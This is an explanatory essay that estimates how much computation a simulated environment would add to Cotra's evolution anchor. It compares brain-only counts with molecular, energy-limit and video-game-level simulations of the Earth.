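# The compute cost of simulating an environment in which intelligence could evolve

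## What rerunning evolution on a computer would require

Natural selection took several hundred million years to produce human intelligence from early animals with nervous systems. Several writers, among them the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, take this as evidence that people can build machines of similar ability, since deliberate engineering should be able to achieve what a blind process did. In the most literal version of this argument, engineers could repeat evolution itself on a fast enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and it depends heavily on how much computing would be needed.

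Estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution usually start with brains. But animals evolved in an environment of soil, water, weather, food and predators, and a programmer would have to compute some substitute for it, along with the bodies through which simulated animals sense and act. Simulating the environment might add little to the total computation, or it might take far more than everything else.

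### Units and method

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A computer's speed is the number of operations it completes each second, written FLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimates that training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need about eight years to do that much work. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

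An evolutionary algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. The program scores each candidate on some task, discards the low scorers and copies the rest with small random changes, sometimes mixing parts of two parents. It repeats this cycle with each new generation for as long as the computing budget allows. Shulman and Bostrom note that the scoring step, called fitness evaluation, typically takes the most computation.

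Evaluating fitness for intelligence would take a great deal of computation. Nobody can judge a brain by inspecting its blueprint, so the program has to let the brain develop, learn and act before measuring how well it did. One fitness evaluation may therefore require simulating a whole life, including both the brain and whatever it acts on.

### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra derived the best-known figure for the brains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and used biology to guess how much compute that would take. Her largest guess, the evolution anchor, is the number of FLOP that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

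Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the split between animals and their nearest relatives, about 600 million years ago. That is a little under 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the number of creatures alive at any moment she looks to nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Estimates of their population run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she takes 10^21. She assumes that one worm's nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP/s, noting that the laboratory species *C. elegans* has roughly 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. The rest is multiplication:

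10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra checks the choice of a worm as the average ancestor by comparing the worms with humans. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the total for the worms. Humans were also rare or absent for nearly all of the period, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. On these figures, training PaLM took as much computation as all animal brains perform in a quarter of a second.

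Cotra says that this estimate is rough and that she gave this anchor less thought than any of her others. It may leave out the evolution of whatever came before true neurons. It may also understate the computation needed for early animals with very few neurons, because simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She doesn't correct for either possibility. She also thinks that engineers could improve on natural selection, but she doesn't lower the estimate for that, which she calls "an easy fudge" to make up for the omissions. The point about DNA matters because it means that something other than neurons could account for most of the computation.

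In the final forecast, Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. Another 80% went to five hypotheses that require less computation, and the last 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor's estimate would be too low. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges the forecast's median date of about 2050 to be roughly twenty years too late, mainly because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. He also says that dropping every anchor except a human-sized brain with a planning horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's output. The evolution anchor therefore has little effect on the forecast. People who rely on it mostly treat it as an upper bound, an amount of computation that should be enough if approaches requiring less fail, but this use is disputed.

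### Cotra's assumption about the environment

Cotra's formulas contain no term for the environment in which a model trains. In the part of her report that answers objections, she says that all of the anchors assume that running the model accounts for the overwhelming majority of the computation. Elsewhere in the report, she expects the environment to be "substantially cheaper computationally than running the agent".

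Her firmest reason is that for models that work only with text, code, images, audio or video, the environment is a string of stored symbols or pixels, and serving it takes negligible computation compared with a large model. She also thinks some abstract mathematical environments could take very little computation to run and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thinks such low-compute environments are probably enough for transformative AI, but says she is "not confident".

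Cotra concedes that it is "less clear" whether the model would still use most of the computation if the simulated world had complex physics or other creatures, but she believes it would. As she understands it, the programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games' engines. Those programs are far from perfect play, so developers could put larger models into the same games, and she doubts that the computation needed for worlds will have to grow faster than the computation needed for agents. If the world must contain other intelligent agents, they can be copies of the model being trained.

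The evidence here is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When a game engine uses roughly as much compute as the model playing the game, the environment takes about as much compute as the brain. The environment's share becomes negligible only if models grow and their environments do not, which is a guess about what future training will need. The guess was common, though. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, another projection from the same period, also estimates that simulating training data will take little compute compared with the model, while self-play and training among several agents will take more.

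### The missing term

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that nobody can compute how neurons would fire without also computing the stimuli that reach them. Adding the missing cost to Cotra's sum gives:

total FLOP = (brain FLOP/s + environment FLOP/s) × simulated seconds

The first quantity in the bracket gives the brain term, the compute needed to run the nervous systems of all the simulated creatures. The second gives the environment term, the compute needed for everything else: bodies, terrain, weather, physics and the signals that reach the senses. A simulated second is one second of time inside the simulation, however long the computer takes to produce it. The environment ratio is the environment term divided by the brain term, so the total is 10^41 × (1 + ratio).

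Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, offered a scale for judging how much the omission matters. Applied to Cotra's figures, it looks like this:

| Environment ratio | Environment FLOP/s | Total FLOP | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^41 | within the model's precision |
| 1 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^41 | concerning |
| 10 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^42 | a mistake |
| 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^51 | a disaster |

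Yagudin is arguably too strict about the middle rows. Estimates of the nematode population span a factor of 100, and Cotra spread her distribution for this anchor over many orders of magnitude. A ratio of 10 would be small compared with that spread, although a consistent upward error is worse than random error for anyone who wants an upper bound. A ratio of 10^10 would be large even for a distribution that wide. Sempere did not settle on a value, and considered worlds ranging from a popular video game to a planet with a full atmosphere.

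How much compute an environment needs relative to the brains in it depends on the size of those brains. Suppose, purely for illustration, that simulating a body and its immediate surroundings takes 10^10 FLOP/s per animal. That is a negligible 10^-5 of the compute for a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, but a million times the compute for a nematode's brain at 10^4 FLOP/s. Cotra's comparison with video games concerns one fairly large network in one world, whereas nearly all the animals in her evolution anchor are worms. If the environment took only as much compute as the brains, each worm would have just 10^4 FLOP/s for its body, its senses and its share of the soil.

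The compute needed to simulate terrain and weather grows with the area of the world and the detail of the simulation, and much less with the number of animals, because many animals share the same surroundings. Cotra considers reducing compute by simulating smaller populations, since natural populations were as large as their habitats could support, probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need. This would reduce the compute for brains and bodies, but would barely change the compute for terrain and weather unless the simulated world were also smaller.

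Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment, but gave up, as they explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). The Earth did not come about through arithmetic operations, so there is no natural conversion into FLOP. They also could not tell how the compute that present-day simulators use would scale to a world with vastly more interactions. They then spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve. But a smaller world would hold a smaller population, so the estimate would rest on speculation about what could suffice. This would remove the appeal of the evolution anchor, which was that it described what had in fact sufficed.

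Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's work, lists three things a rerun of evolution would need besides simulated neurons. The first is a complex environment that mimics the Earth over the course of evolution. The second is a space of possible brain designs as broad as the one natural selection explored. The third is a way to connect the brains to the environment by simulating the relevant parts of bodies, such as sensors and effectors. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect the technology to be an obstacle. She thinks the simulation could take up a significant fraction of the total compute, but gives no figure.

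### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate eight years before Cotra, using insects instead of worms. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons alive at a time. Humans add almost nothing to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

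They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of this in one year. Each second of running time must cover a billion simulated seconds, so the speed required is 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the cost of one neuron in FLOP/s. That last factor depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour the programmer chooses to model. Working through the costs that they list gives the following:

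| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

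Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their factors, but the lower end is three orders of magnitude too low. A total of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, and every model they list needs more than that.

Correcting the slip strengthens one of their conclusions, that even a century of continued progress would not make computers fast enough. They compare the requirement with Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the pace they quote, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century would bring about fifteen orders of magnitude and a machine of roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That would just about meet the printed lower end of the requirement but fall short of the recomputed one by a factor of a thousand.

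The recomputed lower end for total compute is within a factor of about three of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, partly by luck, since the two estimates count different animals and assign them different amounts of compute. In the rest of the table, the choice of neuron model alone changes the total by ten orders of magnitude, as much as the worst row on Yagudin's scale. A more realistic neuron model raises the total but lowers the ratio of environment compute to brain compute, so an environment that needs far more compute than a schematic brain may need a negligible amount compared with a brain with realistic neurons.

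### Designing a world for intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom, like Cotra, left bodies and surroundings out of their figures, but they discuss at some length what kind of world a rerun should have, which she does not. They observe that evolution had access to a physically realistic world "for free", and that a virtual world of similar realism would take far more computation than a toy one. They mention using robots in the real world instead of simulating one, but dismiss this in a footnote as too slow and too expensive.

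Their main reply is that engineers probably shouldn't aim to copy nature. Natural selection did not favour intelligence as such. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could build an artificial selection environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving over fast instincts or sharp eyesight, with tests that get harder gradually. AI programs already worked in such settings in 2012, proving theorems in symbolic worlds or competing in simple game tournaments. A well-chosen test might even establish an organism's competence in far fewer operations than simulating its brain over a natural lifespan.

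If this is right, the environment not only adds computation but also affects how long the simulation must run. A world that selects for intelligence more directly would need fewer generations, and therefore fewer simulated seconds, which multiply both the brain term and the environment term. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding nature's inefficiencies could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude. They say the number could be 5, 10 or 25.

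All of this is an argument from plausibility. They point to no abstract world in which general intelligence has evolved, and they do not estimate how much computation a suitable one would require. A sceptic can answer that general intelligence is known to have evolved only on Earth, and that nobody knows which of Earth's features were responsible. They themselves allow, when discussing luck in evolution, that physical law, the arrangement of the planets and Earth's geology might all have favoured intelligence more than a simulated substitute would, though they think it relatively unlikely that such background conditions would trouble AI designers much.

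A sceptic who does not know which features of the environment mattered can be safe only by simulating more of them, and each addition increases the compute required. Shulman and Bostrom consider the extreme case, a world accurate down to its microphysics, and conclude that its computing requirements would be utterly infeasible.

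## Copying the Earth in full: atom counts and energy limits

Shulman and Bostrom did not estimate the compute needed to simulate a world down to its microphysics. A blogger writing as Meandering Moose attempted an estimate in 2022, arguing that anyone counting the computation in evolution has no good reason to stop at neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt corrected this estimate in their review of the evolution anchor, and also discussed another for the whole planet that starts from the energy in sunlight.

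### Selection acts on whole organisms

Meandering Moose bases the count on what changes as intelligence develops. Over a human lifetime the brain changes, and each firing neuron helps move it to a slightly better state, so counting neural operations makes sense. Evolution changes DNA instead, and what an animal learns does not alter the DNA it passes on. Natural selection responds only to how well the whole animal survives and breeds in its surroundings. A firing neuron matters to selection through its effect on survival, as do a heartbeat, a meal and a drought. Meandering Moose concludes that the count should not privilege neural computation and, since DNA is a molecule, should begin with molecules.

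The argument supports simulating bodies and surroundings, but it gives much weaker support for simulating molecules. Evolutionary algorithms store a genome as a string of symbols, then mutate and copy it without simulating atoms. And if details matter only as far as they affect fitness, most atoms matter almost not at all, since an animal drinking from a lake fares the same whichever water molecules it swallows. Meandering Moose assumes molecular detail but allows that the right level might be the cell or quantum mechanics.

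The sum starts with 10^28 atoms in a human body:

10^28 atoms × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and surroundings = 10^44 atoms

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The original post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but neither figure follows from the factors it lists. Ahuja and Schmidt treat 10^70 as a probable typo and use 10^60. They also call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and point out that not every atom in every human can have mattered to the evolution of intelligence. But the factor is too small for a full copy of the planet's surface, because the atmosphere alone has about 2 × 10^44 atoms and the oceans have about 10^47.

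### The cost of moving atoms

One operation per atom per second is far too low an estimate, as Meandering Moose suspected. Molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate matter atom by atom, computes the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) reports that most of the computation goes into calculating the forces. Programs usually do this with a force field, a set of tables and formulas that approximates the results of quantum chemistry.

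Atoms vibrate so fast that simulating them requires extremely short time steps. *FOSS solution for Molecular Dynamics Simulation Automation and Collaboration with MDSGAT* (2025) gives the common range as 1 to 5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so one simulated second takes between 2 × 10^14 and 10^15 steps. A millisecond, long enough for some proteins to fold, takes up to a trillion steps.

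The number of operations in each step depends on the force field. Simulations commonly compute direct forces only between atoms within 1.2 nanometres of each other, and an atom in water has roughly 700 neighbours in that range. Computing each pair once, at a few dozen operations per pair, takes about 10^4 operations per atom per step. Newer programs replace the force field with a neural network trained on quantum calculations, which is more accurate but needs more computation. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports a speed of 100 million atom-steps per second for such a model on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI and much scientific simulation. A 450-watt GPU that uses 10^-11 joules per operation performs about 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each atom-step could take up to about 5 × 10^5 operations.

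With 10^44 atoms and 10^16 seconds, the totals become:

| Method | FLOP/s per atom | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Meandering Moose's assumption | 1 | 10^60 |
| Ordinary force field, 5-femtosecond steps | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^78 |
| Ordinary force field, 1-femtosecond steps | 10^19 | 10^79 |
| Neural-network forces, 1-femtosecond steps | 5 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^80 |

In the third row, simulating the world takes 10^63 FLOP/s, compared with 10^25 for all the brains in Cotra's estimate. The environment ratio is therefore 10^38, far above the 10^10 that Yagudin called a disaster.

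Ahuja and Schmidt expect the true compute requirement to be even higher, because the work grows faster than the number of atoms. That holds for quantum-mechanical methods in which every atom interacts with every other, but it is less true of large molecular dynamics runs, which ignore direct forces beyond a short distance and can divide space among many chips. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) cites a program that kept 70% of its efficiency as the simulated system and the number of GPUs grew together, up to 5,120 GPUs.

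Chemistry is a more serious problem. An ordinary force field fixes in advance which atoms bond to which, so it cannot represent digestion or the copying of DNA. Neural-network forces can represent these processes, but the record-setting runs each use a network trained for one material. A general-purpose network that covers molecules, metals and catalysts can handle only tens of thousands of atoms per computing node, according to the same paper. Simulating a biosphere would require a general-purpose network, so even the figure in the last row of the table may be too low.

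### The largest simulations so far

*Unlocking Multi-Component Bulk-Materials Molecular Dynamics with a Small-Footprint Machine Learning Interatomic Potential* (2026) describes simulations of about a billion atoms on 144 GPUs. Simulations of this size previously required tens of thousands of GPUs. *SMC-AI* (2026) describes a simulation of four trillion atoms that uses a Monte Carlo method, which randomly samples likely arrangements of atoms rather than following their motion through time.

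The largest of the 2026 runs, in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, simulates the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel to study changes over years. A supercomputer working at 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s handles 708,600 blocks of two trillion atoms each, or 1.4 × 10^18 atoms, which together would fill about a fiftieth of a cubic millimetre. A year contains 3 × 10^22 femtoseconds, so the program cannot be following every atomic vibration. Steel allows far more shortcuts than the inside of a cell does, because it is a regular crystal in which most atoms stay put most of the time.

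Simulations of living matter are much smaller or much coarser. The largest biological system among the record runs is the protein shell of HIV in water, with 44 million atoms. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026) lists an all-atom simulation of part of a human cell, containing 10 to 14 large molecules. The simulation covers 35 microseconds in about 17 billion steps of 2 femtoseconds each.

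Researchers modeling a whole organism have concentrated on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists have cut down to 452 protein-coding genes. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) showed how to build a molecular model of the whole cell from particles that each represent several atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a similar model at half the cell's real diameter, with 7,193 proteins. Both are mainly advances in assembling a model, which is still far from simulating the cell's life.

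*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a minimal cell's life cycle, from growth and DNA replication to division. The model tracks where molecules are in the cell and how fast they react, but not their individual atoms. Simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two GPUs, one of them used only for copying the chromosome (University of Illinois, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). ScienceBlog reports that the main analysis, which covered 50 simulated cells, took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

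These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute needed for atomic detail. The real cell is about 400 nanometres across and, at the density of water, would contain about three billion atoms. Simulating that many atoms is now feasible, but 105 minutes contain 6 × 10^18 femtosecond steps. At 100 million atom-steps per second, one GPU would need about six trillion years to complete them. Thornburg and colleagues needed about 300 GPU-hours per cell, roughly 10^14 times less.

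The simulated cell took about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s if both GPUs ran at full speed throughout, which they surely did not. That is several times what Cotra allows for a human brain. The Earth has something like 10^30 single-celled microbes, so simulating them all in this way for 10^16 seconds would take up to about 10^62 FLOP. Leaving out the atoms thus reduces the molecular estimate by some seventeen orders of magnitude, but the total is still 10^21 times the evolution anchor, before adding any plants, animals, water or air.

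### Energy as a limit on computation

The other way to estimate the compute needed to simulate the whole planet is to treat the Earth as a computer with a known power supply and calculate how much computing that supply could support. This method doesn't require choosing a level of detail.

The energy limit relies on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvins, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, as *Bits per Joule* notes. The limit covers only operations that destroy information, so it would not apply to a computer that could run every step backwards, though nobody builds practical computers that way.

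John Norton disputes Landauer's principle. In *A Hot Mess*, he argues that Landauer's paper was speculative, and that later attempts to prove its claims either use flawed arguments or contradict standard thermal physics. If he is right, an estimate that depends on Landauer's figure loses its basis, but this doesn't affect an estimate based on the measured efficiency of brains.

Ege Erdil used the limit to estimate the computation in evolution, in a forum post titled *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, roughly the sunlight that the planet absorbs and later radiates away. At 3 kelvins, the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the deductions that Erdil then makes:

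| Deduction | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 2 |
| Total | 10 to 13 |

This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil chooses 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years, and considers that "sufficiently big to be safe".

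The deductions agree fairly well with independent figures. Photosynthesis captures about 3 × 10^21 joules a year, according to earlier work cited in roboticist Alan Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. That is a little under a thousandth of the energy budget, so removing three orders of magnitude for energy that life doesn't use is about right.

With the first two deductions, a FLOP takes 10^6 to 10^8 times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, which is about seven million times the minimum at 300 kelvins and within Erdil's range. According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025), current GPUs are less efficient than this, using about 10^-11 joules per FLOP, or more than a billion times the minimum for a bit.

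### Sunlight at the efficiency of a brain

Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's limit was too loose, and replaced Landauer's minimum with the energy efficiency of humans. One version divides a brain's energy use by the FLOP it performs. The other, which they call the caloric approach, uses the energy of the whole body instead. They reason that a joule in a human yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, most of which only warms rock, air and water, so either rate should still give an upper bound. The brain version gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the caloric one 2 × 10^40.

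Applying the same efficiencies to all the sunlight gives much larger numbers. Over a billion years the Earth absorbs 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which makes 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A body uses about 100 watts, which makes 4 × 10^46. Their published results are more than a million times smaller, so nearly the whole reduction comes from how much sunlight they count:

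| Energy counted | Joules over a billion years | FLOP at brain efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All absorbed sunlight | 4 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^47 |
| Energy captured by photosynthesis | 3 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^44 |
| Energy implied by their result | 1.2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt mention that about 23% of solar energy reflects back into space and that the atmosphere absorbs another 29%, but those losses only halve the total. Counting only the energy captured by photosynthesis lowers it by a further three orders of magnitude. Reaching their figure also requires assuming that only about one part in 2,500 of the energy plants capture powers computation. That is believable, since animals eat a small part of what plants produce and nervous tissue is a small part of most animals, but it is a judgement about ecology and much less certain than the strength of sunlight.

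So these bounds are less strict than their derivation from the Earth's energy budget suggests. Cotra's count of 10^41 is slightly above both, which would be impossible if the count were exact and the bounds were strict. The bounds also depend on estimates of the brain's computation, which Ahuja and Schmidt note run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Using those extremes in the brain version gives results from 6 × 10^37 to 4 × 10^47 FLOP.

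### Whether the limit applies to a simulation

Ahuja and Schmidt argue that even if Erdil's 10^45 FLOP is a sound limit on what the Earth computed, simulating the Earth and its surroundings could require more, because simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. They think the energy approach allows more than enough compute for all neural activity, but probably not enough to simulate an environment.

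At Landauer's limit, erasing 32 bits at room temperature takes about 10^-19 joules, which is the minimum energy for a 32-bit FLOP. The molecular estimate of 10^79 FLOP would therefore require 10^60 joules, more than 10^26 times all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs in a billion years. Yet that sunlight was enough to move all the Earth's molecules. A computer calculating how two water molecules collide erases thousands of bits of intermediate results, while the molecules collide without erasing them. Landauer's limit applies to the computer's erasures, and we can infer very little from it about how much calculation is needed to imitate the collision.

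In a later essay, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield conjectures more generally that simulating a complex system in any non-trivial way uses more energy than the system itself does. He thinks the gap grows with fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces the real behaviour. He says, from long experience of writing simulators, that each additional 1% of fidelity takes far more than 1% extra energy, and he suspects that perfect fidelity would take an infinite amount.

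The conjecture is too strong as a general law. Weather models use a tiny fraction of the energy that drives the weather, because they ignore almost everything the air does. The conjecture looks much more plausible for living things. A bacterium uses roughly a trillionth of a watt, so one 105-minute cycle takes a few billionths of a joule. Simulating that cycle on two 450-watt GPUs for six days takes about 5 × 10^8 joules, some 10^17 times more, even though the model leaves out individual atoms.

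Winfield's own example is a creature on the scale of a nematode. He estimates that simulating one takes 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times the 0.004 joules an hour used by a real organism weighing a milligram. His figure comes from a typical experiment in which 100 simulated robots, with controllers of up to about 100 artificial neurons, evolve for 1,000 generations. A desktop workstation completes the run in ten hours and uses about 9,000 kilojoules, which is 90 joules for each robot tested, or 9 joules an hour over the ten hours.

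But no single robot lives for ten hours. If a test covered one minute of simulated time, the rate would be 5,400 joules an hour and the ratio would exceed a million. The comparison therefore supports the direction of Winfield's claim, but the factor of 2,000 means little. The comparison also gives no environment ratio. Winfield's later essay attributes the 9 joules to the nervous system alone, whereas the original experiment included the robots' bodies and the physics of their world.

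Winfield then estimates the energy needed to evolve human-equivalent AI. If one fitness test uses energy e, the whole process uses e × population × generations. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that simulating a creature of that complexity would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as simulating the worm-like robot, and more once longer tests are included. He puts e at 10^17 joules. He multiplies this by a million to cover populations, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs, which gives 10^23 joules, or 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010, so this is about 200 years of energy use at that rate.

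Winfield's e seems too high, and his factor of a million seems too low. Scaling up the 90 joules for one robot gives 10^12 to 10^14 joules, so longer tests would have to raise the energy use at least a thousandfold to reach e. Winfield himself calls the factor of a million very optimistic, and it is only ten times the number of tests in the small robot experiment.

Winfield offers the total as a reason to doubt that artificial evolution will ever produce such an AI. But a current GPU could perform only about 10^34 FLOP with 10^23 joules, a ten-millionth of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor. Performing all 10^41 FLOP at the same efficiency would take 10^30 joules, or nearly two billion years of human energy use at the 2010 rate, and that covers only the brains, not the world around them.

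Winfield considers it impossible to say how much of the living world a rerun of evolution could leave out. He estimates that natural human evolution used between 8,000 and 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules of energy. The low figure counts only direct human ancestors, without the plants they ate or the insects that pollinated those plants. The high figure counts all the energy that photosynthesis ever captured. Species shaped one another's surroundings as they evolved, and he sees no way to separate those that mattered to human intelligence from the rest.

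## A planet simulated at the quality of a video game

A simulated world can look convincing without modeling molecules or even cells. Game engines compute roughly what a player will notice, and weather models represent the air over a whole town with about a thousand numbers. Simulating a planet at this level of detail would take far less compute than the copies of the Earth considered so far, and possibly less than simulating the brains of its animals.

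### From Minecraft to a weather supercomputer

Sempere illustrated his objection with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Running AlphaGo requires keeping track of the board as well as running its neural network. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, thought that counting only neurons probably leaves out orders of magnitude of computation.

The Go example shows that the environment term exists, but the term is small there because updating a Go board takes a trivial number of operations compared with running the network. The size of the term depends on how elaborate the world has to be, and Sempere offered two reference points. The first is Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and hunt in a landscape of cubic blocks. Its recommended processor and graphics card can together perform about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The second is a planet as large as the Earth with a complex atmosphere, for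 which he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He thought that such a planet might need vastly more computing power than current supercomputers could supply.

If each machine took one second to produce one simulated second, the totals over 10^16 seconds would be:

| Environment | FLOP/s | Total FLOP | Environment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft on one computer | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
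| Weather supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^-9 |

Both totals would be negligible compared with 10^41. Simulating a world could take more computing power than any existing supercomputer has and still need little compute compared with the brains, since Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s for brains equals the power of about 170 million of these weather computers.

Ahuja and Schmidt estimated a similar range, from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP. For the upper end, they multiplied the peak speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, by the number of simulated seconds. That peak speed is 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They note that this method overstates the requirement. By their own figures, the machine simulated a day of the global atmosphere in 1,518 seconds, 57 times faster than real time, while working at 58% of its peak. The correct figure is therefore about a hundred times lower,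 at 4 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, or 4 × 10^27 in total.

Simulating the Earth's whole atmosphere therefore takes slightly less compute than running one copy of Minecraft. The atmosphere model needs so little because it divided the globe into cells about 10 kilometres across. Minecraft's blocks are a metre across, and the game updates only those near its players. If the active area around one player is about 300 metres on each side, covering the Earth would take about five billion copies of the game. That is roughly 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or one four-thousandth of the compute for the brains.

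### A graphics card for every ten metres

A commenter on Sempere's post came at the problem from the other end. Instead of choosing a world and working out what it would need, the commenter asked how good a world a fixed budget could buy. If brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, then another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would not change the estimate much. Dividing that by the Earth's surface gives:

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 square metres = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre

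8 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 100 square metres = 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s per 10-metre square

The commenter rounded the last figure to 10^12, about what a high-end graphics card can do (at least in high-precision arithmetic), and thought this was probably enough for a very detailed physics simulation. That figure is more than a thousand times what Minecraft would use over the same area. If it were too little, the simulation could use a planet a tenth the size with more habitable land, or move compute from empty regions to those with animals. The commenter also noted that Cotra's distribution extends about six orders of magnitude either side of her estimate, so a thousand times more compute for the environment would still fit inside it.

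The last of these suggestions is the weakest. An environment ratio of 400 is within the error bars, but it raises the central estimate from 10^41 to 4 × 10^43, and Yagudin would call it a mistake. The basic budget is sounder because its ratio of 0.4 lies between the values Yagudin considered harmless and concerning, and it leaves the total at 1.4 × 10^41.

A budget per square metre suits land better than water, though. A 10-metre square of ocean is on average about 3.7 kilometres deep and holds 370,000 cubic metres of water, so one graphics card would provide less than 3 million FLOP/s per cubic metre. Animals lived almost entirely in the sea for roughly the first third of the period that Cotra counts.

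### What is left for a worm

Cotra's 10^21 nematodes average about two million per square metre of the Earth's surface, or 200 million per 10-metre square. Sharing the budget of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s equally among them leaves 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's body, senses and surroundings. If the program updates the world 100 times a second, each update can use 40 operations per worm, which is about enough to move a single point through space and check whether it has hit something.

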